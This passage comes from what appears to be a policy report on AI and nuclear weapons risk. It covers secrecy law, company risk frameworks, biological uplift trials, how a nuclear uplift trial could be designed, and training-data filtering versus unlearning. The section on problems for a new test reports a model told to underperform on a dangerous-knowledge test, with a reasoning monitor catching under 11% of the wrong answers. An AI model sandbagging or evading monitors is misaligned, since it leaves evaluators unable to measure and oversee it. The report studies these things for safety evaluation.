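The researcher would have trouble finding out whether the information is accurate. Officials who know may not say, and the researcher can't safely ask outside experts to check it, because showing it to them could be an unlawful disclosure. Publishing the information would risk prosecution or a court order. Reassuring results carry much less risk, so they are more likely to become public.

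The absence of alarming publications could mean that outside researchers have never found dangerous help in a model, or that some found it and followed the law by not publishing. It is therefore weaker evidence of safety in this field than in most others.

Even careful testers may be prosecuted. Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, explain that the Atomic Energy Act's criminal penalties apply to people who communicate or receive Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Although this seems to exclude researchers with good motives, the judge in the 1979 case over Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb largely took the "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

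#### Whether a model's own answer could be secret

In the Morland case, the government claimed that a skilful combination of public facts can be dangerous even when each fact is harmless, which is also what people now fear from language models. It accepted that the scientific information in the article was publicly available, but argued that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge, with some apprehension, temporarily blocked publication, an order the government could hardly have won if it had accepted the redundancy argument.

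Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a model's answer the same way. They see a high chance of liability under the Act even if the model only combined public sources. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, could subpoena a developer suspected of disclosing such information.

Zhang and Henderson think the way a company releases a model could matter too. If the company keeps the model on its own computers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only particular answers would count as secret. If it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, anyone can run the model. Filtering is then extremely difficult, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson suggest that in this case the model itself, or the part of it that holds the nuclear information,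 might be secret from the moment of training.

These predictions about how courts might apply a 1954 law are uncertain. The 1979 ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. Whether someone has violated the Act also depends on what they intended or had reason to believe. A developer may not know what its model can work out, and the user who asked the question may be the more obvious defendant.

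Zhang and Henderson point out that companies' own warnings about nuclear risk could help the government show that the companies had reason to expect harm. If so, a developer that investigates the danger and publishes its concerns could be worse off in court than one that never investigates. That would discourage the testing that could settle how much models add to the open literature.

Zhang and Henderson propose that the government set clear thresholds and open a regular route to official testing. A few large companies can rely on private conversations with officials, as Anthropic's partnership shows, but smaller developers may soon have models that raise the same concerns. Zhang and Henderson want the tests to cover models with public weights and AI systems that can do scientific research on their own. They also doubt whether restricting information will remain useful if ordinary people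 can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments might then do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon, which is close to the sceptics' advice to guard nuclear material.

### How developers classify nuclear risk

The difficulty of testing has influenced company policy. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI no longer measures nuclear risk for each major release. It measures only "tracked categories", which must meet five criteria, and it classes nuclear weapons as a "research category". OpenAI has not published how nuclear weapons fare on each criterion, but its other statements suggest which ones they don't meet.

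| Criterion | What it requires | How nuclear weapons seem to fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable way for AI to lead to severe harm | Disputed, since sceptics think material blocks the way |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Fails without classified information |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Clearly meets it |
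| Net new | An outcome impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with earlier tools, such as those of 2021 | Depends on the actor and the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that is immediate or that nobody can prevent from following | Clearly meets it |

Nuclear weapons most clearly fail the criterion of measurability. OpenAI says that research categories either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or could weaken the safeguards against other dangers, and only the first description fits nuclear weapons.

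A bomb built by a small group, or cheaply by a poor state, would still count as "net new," so that criterion is less of an obstacle than it appears. But to apply it, OpenAI would have to know whether a model made such a bomb possible, and OpenAI says it can't fully study that question.

OpenAI's nuclear research category covers a model that could significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, without anyone detecting it. This includes theft and hidden state programmes as well as weapon design, and saved time counts as a danger even if the actor would eventually have succeeded anyway. If a model reached that level, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

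#### The 2026 governance framework

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, partly to comply with Californian and European law. It lists nuclear weapons alongside chemical, biological and radiological ones as a systemic risk, and uses a lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A nuclear explosion in a city would meet both thresholds, while a device that only scattered radioactive material might meet just the newer one.

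OpenAI defines its two upper risk tiers entirely by help with biological or chemical threats. A model that gave major help with a nuclear weapon would therefore not qualify for any tier above the lowest, however dangerous the company judged it to be.

The lowest tier also includes much of the help described in the case for concern, such as gathering public information within a field, finding relevant scientific papers, diagnosing common faults and giving step-by-step guidance with specific figures. OpenAI regards these as a minimal advantage over public sources or as minor uplift. People who think novices fail because they can't combine sources or diagnose faults would call the same abilities substantial. The definitions therefore rest on a disputed judgment about marginal uplift.

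OpenAI also treats uncertainty about biological and nuclear risks differently. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed one of its thresholds, it has sometimes acted as if the model had. In biology, this leads to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, so the same uncertainty leads to more research and discussions with national security officials. The difference is defensible if the difficulty of obtaining fissile material provides protection that biology lacks, but OpenAI has not shown that the remaining danger is small.

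#### What companies test now

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the 2025 framework, reported on three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in the same three categories and includes no nuclear test. It rates the model at the highest level for cybersecurity and the second highest for biology and chemistry. OpenAI therefore published more about the nuclear abilities of o1 than about those of a much more capable model released 21 months later.

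Anthropic has also concentrated its strictest controls on other fields, judging by the examples it gives. In June 2026 it released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields, and Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity as examples. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Meta's framework omits nuclear weapons. A company can still monitor nuclear misuse without a formal threshold for it, as Anthropic does with its classifier.

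The US government has recently given hacking more public attention. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the Trump administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities. Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official did not explain how the government would report the results. We can't tell from this public programme whether the NNSA is secretly testing more models on nuclear questions.

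#### Problems for a new test

GPT-6 Astra's biology and monitoring tests illustrate two problems that a company would face if it repeated the o1 evaluation today. The first is that the model may refuse to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about biological work, but it declined to answer many of them fully. Counting all those replies as correct would raise the score to 90%. Its real ability could be anywhere between those figures, so whether it beat the experts' 80% depends on how testers treat the refusals. Testing a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with o1, avoids most of this uncertainty.

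The other problem is that a capable model can do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The monitor caught nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI had ordered the deception, so the result doesn't show whether the model tends to do this without being told. Deliberate underperformance would be especially hard to notice in tests on nuclear questions, because few people know what a full and honest answer would contain.

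## What biological uplift trials found and whether their methods carry over

Uplift trials in biology compare people who have a language model with similar people who don't, on the same task. People with models have written much better plans for hazardous biological work. But in the largest laboratory trial, they were no more likely than people without models to complete the main tasks.

### How an uplift trial works

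The researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that any difference in talent or training between the groups is due to chance. One group gets a language model and the web, while the control group gets only the web, so that the comparison measures what the model adds beyond web search. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model.

Before seeing any results, the researchers should state which outcome matters most and how large an effect would be worrying. Otherwise, they could pick whichever of many measures supported their view.

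Random assignment evens out groups only if they are fairly large. With five people in each group, one unusually able person can raise a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers therefore report a range of plausible values around each result and call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

### Trials of written plans

The two best-known early trials date from January 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. RAND had 36 people from varied backgrounds plan a biological attack in small teams, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a model. The models often refused requests, which may have hidden some of their abilities. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists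 who had the model and 0.25 points higher for students who had it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. It argued that a convincing study needs both a sound account of how a model would lead to harm and a rigorous test of that account, and that existing work was often speculative or weak in its methods. Later results have made its conclusion about the evidence out of date, but its criticism of methods still applies to several of the newer trials.

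Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger effect. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using Opus 4 without safeguards scored on average about 2.5 times as high as the control group and made far fewer critical mistakes. Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training, so it added stricter protections as a precaution. The Institute listed no such trials by six other AI developers.

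#### The 2026 protocol trial

Anthropic later recruited people with more training. In its trial of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scoring guide that included 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The table includes an earlier trial of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic used for comparison.

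| Model | Attempts | Average critical mistakes, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the points and a control group of six earned 37%, which is a statistically significant difference. The comparison between models is less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to work their 16 hours.

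Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical mistakes would be notable. The Mythos Preview group's average was well above that, and even its best protocol contained two. All the protocols would therefore have failed, although the scores showed substantial uplift.

The threshold makes sense if the chance of a working protocol is what matters. If the 18 mistakes were equally likely and independent, fewer than 1% of protocols would have no mistakes at an average of 4.3 per protocol, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. A further improvement in the average could therefore matter much more than the improvement Anthropic measured.

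Anthropic also gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both heavily helped by the model and likely to succeed, and noted that the model sometimes developed unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise, so it is closer to OpenAI's expert ratings of o1 than to an uplift trial.

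The evidence has become harder to interpret as models have improved. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of a later version and urged the company to run larger tests with human participants.

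### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models could use several from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their accuracy was roughly 17%, compared with roughly 5% for those without. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but this appears to be an odds ratio, since the difference in accuracy is only a little more than threefold.

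About five in six answers were still wrong, but the questions were hard for specialists too. Zhang and colleagues had scores on four of the question sets from experts who used the web without AI, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets.

The trial had some weaknesses. Ten participants switched between working with and without the models in a fixed order rather than a randomly assigned one. A few participants found some of the questions online. In one task everyone received the main research paper, which probably made the models look less useful because the control group didn't have to find it.

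Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full ability. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview alone did about as well as biologists using it. Trials of written work may therefore increasingly measure the model's ability, with the person adding little or even making the work worse.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the web alone or the web plus leading models with their safety filters turned off (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They had to block chatbots and the AI summaries that now often appear in ordinary web searches.

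The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that used a harmless virus to imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

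Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Other measures favoured the models. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they finished about six days earlier. The group with models also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. An analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the core tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It suggests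 that the models helped somewhat, but probably not a huge amount.

The results surprised most experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report predictions from 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median prediction was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, so expertise in a field doesn't ensure accurate predictions of how beginners will do in it.

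Two smaller laboratory trials had the opposite problem. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot with eight people, everyone did surprisingly well on basic tasks, leaving little room for a model to help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees at Los Alamos a standard procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein. After two attempts, four of the five people with OpenAI's o1 had finished, compared with three of the five without it. Tests confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without it. The groups differed by one person on both measures, and experts had helped participants who got stuck.

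#### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Some people took the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge keeps novices from succeeding. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, as you would expect if watching someone work teaches more than reading instructions.

In November 2026, however, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans showed in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had also given a lot of bad advice. In the DNA task, 56 people in the group with models seemed to have requested the right materials, but their notebooks showed that many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so manual work explained fewer of the failures than it had seemed to.

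This part of the task was analysis at a computer, where a model should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody can tell how many participants with the wrong materials would have failed at the manual work anyway.

### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

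Written plans earn points for each correct part, so a plan with an essential error can still earn points even though the procedure would fail in a laboratory. A model can also write most of a plan itself, but in a laboratory a person has to carry out its advice, which may be wrong. When the Los Alamos researchers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with video and voice, it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

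Mistakes can also be easier to notice and correct in laboratory work than in a written test. A novice whose cell culture dies knows that something went wrong, and Active Site's participants could try again as often as they liked. Someone writing a plan gets no such warning. In a laboratory trial, the control group learns from failure too, which may reduce the difference a model makes.

The trials also used different people, models and amounts of time, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap between plans and laboratory results comes from the task itself. Measuring that would require the same participants to write a plan and then carry it out.

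Both kinds of trial can miss what a determined person could achieve. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a picture might have helped the model diagnose a problem. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author notes that many people may be slow to learn to use models well. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

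### A safe proxy for nuclear work

Biologists can use a harmless virus to test much of the skill needed to work with a dangerous one. A nuclear trial would also need a proxy, a safe task that resembles the dangerous one closely enough to be informative. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest five requirements for such a task, and all five are harder to meet at once in nuclear work.

| Requirement | In a biology trial | In a nuclear trial |
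|---|---|---|
| Safe | Use a harmless organism | Avoid hazardous materials and answers that would be secret |
| Hard without a model | Few in the control group succeed | The same, though too few successes make the trial uninformative |
| Representative | Harmless and dangerous organisms need similar techniques | Civilian problems resemble only part of weapon work |
| Divided into parts | People can attempt a later step after failing an earlier one | Each problem can start from a correct answer to the one before |
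| Objective | Instruments count cells and read DNA | Civilian problems have known answers, but the answers to weapon problems are secret |

Making a test problem more representative of weapon design can also make it less safe. Calculating the shielding around a hospital's radiation machine is a safe problem because the method and answer are public, but the results are weak evidence about weapon design. A more realistic problem would provide better evidence, but a correct answer might be Restricted Data.

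One way to reduce the conflict is to test the four kinds of help that people claim models provide, instead of testing weapon work. Participants could combine papers from two unrelated fields, find known mistakes in published research, complete a civilian radiation calculation, and make an ordinary metal part with unfamiliar equipment. University scientists could run and score these tests openly.

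The results might not carry over, even if the tasks were well chosen. Models are trained on less text about secret subjects and would probably give worse answers, but the control group would also find less on the web. Because uplift is the difference between the groups, it could be larger or smaller on weapon problems than on civilian ones.

### Who could lawfully score the work

Anthropic could hire a consultancy to grade biological plans, but only people bound by the no-comment rule could reliably judge answers to realistic nuclear tasks. The scoring guide for those tasks would be as dangerous as the answer key to a public test, because a nuclear version of Anthropic's list of 18 critical mistakes would explain what ruins a weapon design.

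The participants would need security clearances for the same reason the Livermore physicists did, and the model's answers might be secret too. The model would have to run on a government network, because uncleared employees might read the conversations on the developer's ordinary servers. The developer would then have to trust the government with a copy of the model.

Scorers should not know which participants had a model, but an expert may recognise a chatbot's writing style. The trial could reduce this problem by having everyone enter answers in a fixed format, or by scoring numbers and decisions instead of prose.

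### What a plan predicts when material is missing

Biological planning trials leave out much of what an attack would require. The laboratory trial did too, because Active Site supplied the materials and equipment. Leaving out the work of getting materials matters more in nuclear trials, because fissile material may be the hardest thing to get. A trial that assumes participants have it can measure only how much a model raises their chance of success from then on.

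Reports of the trial should therefore describe the effect as uplift for someone who already has material. As in the earlier worked example, calculating the total risk would also require an estimate of the chance of getting material, which would still be a guess.

Even in biology, experts don't expect risk to rise as fast as laboratory success. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people using language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. Given that result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if the trial found no such increase. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attack also depends on motives, materials and other factors.

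Biologists can test whether people who write better protocols do better in the laboratory. Researchers could not run the same test for nuclear weapons, whoever took part in the trial, because nobody will build devices from high- and low-scoring plans to see which work. Experts could compare the plans with secret data and simulations, but that would test only whether a design was sound on paper, not whether its author could build it.

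### Finding suitable participants

Undergraduates are easy to recruit, but a trial with them would show only how much models help novices. A better sample for states and organised groups would be physicists and engineers with doctorates but no weapons experience, like the three at Livermore. There are far fewer of them, their time is expensive, and each would need a clearance.

METR expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder than the Active Site trial, partly because success is difficult to define when the work is new. Using teams also reduces a trial's effective sample size. If 60 people work in teams of three, the trial has 20 independent results rather than 60, because teammates succeed or fail together.

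Real weapon makers may also be more persistent than paid volunteers. Paying volunteers for good results could encourage effort, although Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that it might attract people with unusual motives. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. More would probably leave a nuclear trial that lasted for years.

### How rare success limits a trial

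The Livermore physicists worked as a single team without a comparison group. Suppose that a new trial used many teams, and that 2% would solve a hard problem with just a library and the web. Suppose also that a model would double this to 4%. These rates are invented. The standard formula for the number of teams needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the model and q is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the common practice of accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

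With these rates, p(1 − p) is 0.0196, q(1 − q) is 0.0384 and (q − p)² is 0.0004. The formula gives about 1,140 teams in each group, or 2,280 in all. If each team needed the three person-years that the Livermore design took, the trial would use about 6,800 person-years, compared with about 12 person-years for all the sessions in the Active Site trial.

The next table shows how the number changes with other invented rates.

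| Success without the model | Success with the model | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 2% | 10% | About 135 |
| 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | About 11,700 |

Active Site had this problem on a smaller scale. It planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Detecting that difference would have taken about 75 people per group. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, and by the formula above, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group.

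A small trial with no successes would not be very reassuring either. If 20 teams had a model and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. That uncertainty might be acceptable in an ordinary experiment, but for nuclear weapons the range includes both a negligible danger and a serious one.

Researchers can use fewer teams if they measure something that varies among all of them, such as time taken, mistakes caught or points on a scoring guide. If a model raised average scores by one standard deviation, about 16 teams in each group would be enough to detect it. Detecting an increase half that size would take about 63 per group. However, a higher score may not mean a higher chance of success, as Anthropic's protocol trial showed.

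Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop formal significance tests and instead observe in detail where models help. They still recommend large trials, which are more likely to capture the important ways people use a model. Detailed observation could show which abilities deserve attention, but it can't by itself establish how large the uplift is. Dividing the task into parts is a reasonable compromise, since it gives several measurements from each team and shows where the differences arise.

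### A trial inside a government laboratory

Los Alamos has run and published a small biological uplift trial, with approval from its own human-subjects review board. A nuclear trial at such a laboratory would be much larger and mostly secret. The laboratory could recruit newly hired scientists and engineers before they learned anything about weapons, much as Livermore did in the 1960s.

The laboratory could randomly assign participants to three groups. One would have the open literature and a web search without AI. Another would also have a language model that doesn't refuse, running on a secure network. The last would have an experienced human adviser instead of the model. This would show how the model compares with a hired expert, which the published biological trials have not tested. Researchers could also run the model alone on the same tasks, since it might do as well as the people using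 it.

Each participant would work on a set of short problems, some civilian and some secret. Officials would set the threshold for concern beforehand, and weapon experts who didn't know which group each participant was in would score the results. The researchers could measure how long participants took, how many serious mistakes they made and how many of those mistakes they noticed. They could also ask participants how sure they were of each answer, because a model might make people more confident without making them more accurate.

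The laboratory could publish the number and general background of the participants, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, and whether the effect crossed the threshold. If exact figures were too revealing, it could give the effect in broad bands. It would have to keep the problems, answers, scoring guide and conversations secret. It might also withhold the model's name, at least until newer models had replaced it, to avoid advertising which model was most useful.

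The most valuable result to publish might be how well scores on the civilian problems predicted scores on the secret ones. If the model helped people by similar amounts on both, outside researchers could test later models on civilian problems without handling secrets. Otherwise, the public would know not to rely on such tests.

It would be hard for a nuclear trial to keep up with new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, according to METR, and AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. Security clearances would make a nuclear trial slower. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model in between. A nuclear laboratory could reuse the same problems and add a new group of participants for each important model, as long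 as it gave every group the same conditions and kept recruiting people for the control group.

Outsiders would still have to trust the government's account. An independent panel of cleared scientists could review the design before the trial and certify afterwards that the published summary was accurate. If the laboratory also committed in advance to publishing the summary whatever the result, outsiders would not have to guess what a lack of published results meant, as they do with the NNSA's tests of Claude.

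## Removing nuclear weapons literature from training data while it stays online

A developer doesn't have to wait for such a trial before reducing what its model knows. It can use data filtering, which leaves chosen documents out of the training text. The documents would stay on the web and in libraries, where anyone could still read them, so filtering can only change what the model knows without looking anything up.

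The Frontier Model Forum lists removing information from models as a possible safeguard for nuclear security, but considers its effectiveness an open research question. Most of the experiments on removal concern biology or medicine.

### How filtering works

The developer first chooses what to exclude. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of this process in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon, so they started by having a language model extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.

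The next step is to find similar documents in the training data, which may contain hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for a list of terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A second program, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then classify the rest by their meaning. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second program and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

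The developer then trains a model from scratch on what remains. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They gave the filtered models extra harmless text so that every model trained on the same amount. Otherwise, a filtered model might have done worse because it had trained on less text.

Finally, the developer checks that the model has lost the unwanted knowledge and kept the rest. This is hard because test scores can overstate what a model knows. On the standard biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version that didn't show the choices together.

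Sorting errors can do harm by leaving target documents in the training data or by removing harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second program in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the target documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. In a collection with 1,000 target documents, such a program would miss 20 and remove about 1,250 harmless ones.

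A classifier that scores well on test documents doesn't necessarily filter training data well either. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers at Anthropic on documents that language models had written for the test. When they added the highest-scoring classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

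### What filtered models no longer knew

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about the same as random guessing on the harder version of the biology test. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing whole documents left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model given about one-thirtieth of the training. Removing only words and phrases lowered that fraction to less than 1/7,000. It also did less damage to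 knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Removing passages works better partly because models can learn from short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. Facts about nuclear weapons are similarly scattered through biographies, court reports and newspaper articles that are mostly about something else.

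An incomplete filter may achieve little. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering when a developer identifies only half of the documents it wants to exclude. The filtered model still predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. With an alternative method, which steers specialised knowledge into removable parts of the model, the figure was 60%.

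Two studies, one by Rathi and Radford and one by Roland and colleagues, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But the largest model in either study had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. A much larger model might also be better at working out what its developer had removed.

### How long the removal lasts

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. One common method trains the finished model a little more, so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles its internal signals while other text leaves them as they were. Much of the knowledge seems to survive, because a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) brings it back.

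Shilov and colleagues compared data filtering with unlearning by using each to remove biology from small models trained on English Wikipedia. After unlearning, a model needed 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text to recover, while filtered models needed 85 million to 92 million. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed subject mostly reversed the effects of another unlearning method.

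Unlearning can also fail by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a related method they had applied after training, but the filtered models learned no more dangerous biology than they had known before.

When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the dangerous subject, the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts."

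Later work makes this sound too confident. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. In their own experiment, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins, and restoring the lost ability cost about $80 even for the largest model.

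Computing is therefore a weak barrier, and O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a stronger one. The biology documents and questions they used came from a larger collection that also covered other dangerous subjects and cost more than $200,000 to produce. From this, they infer that gathering good data for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars. In the nuclear case, anyone could lawfully collect the removed documents, but a novice would have trouble knowing which to choose. A developer's list of exclusions would identify them, so the developer would have to keep it secret. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their collection of removed biology text as a precaution.

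Estimates of how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning vary widely. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, removing whole documents lasted only 1.5 times as long as unlearning, while removing words and phrases lasted 13 times as long. In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. Predicting medical text is probably easier than answering expert questions, which may explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*.

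Glarou and Jaggi got much better results by using some of the removed documents to adjust the model at regular intervals during training, making it worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as undoing the filter alone. Undoing the filter combined with unlearning took only 150,000.

Teaching a model false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added altered biology documents to the training data to protect the models further, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that even inaccurate text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

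### How much of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons

Of the seven studies described so far, only two removed any nuclear text, and neither published a score for knowledge of nuclear weapons.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Nuclear text? | How they measured the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology relevant to weapons | No | Biology questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | No | Predicting biology text |
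| Chen and colleagues | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Weapons-related questions, none of them nuclear |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | No | Medical text and questions |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | Yes | Predicting text from each field |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | No | Predictions about viral proteins |
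| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | No | Medical text and questions |

Anthropic's training data filter covered nuclear weapons, and Chen and colleagues reported that it reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. The model scored 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, on a test where guessing would get 25%. The 33% is the reduction in the model's margin over guessing, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The model knew little to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a strong one.

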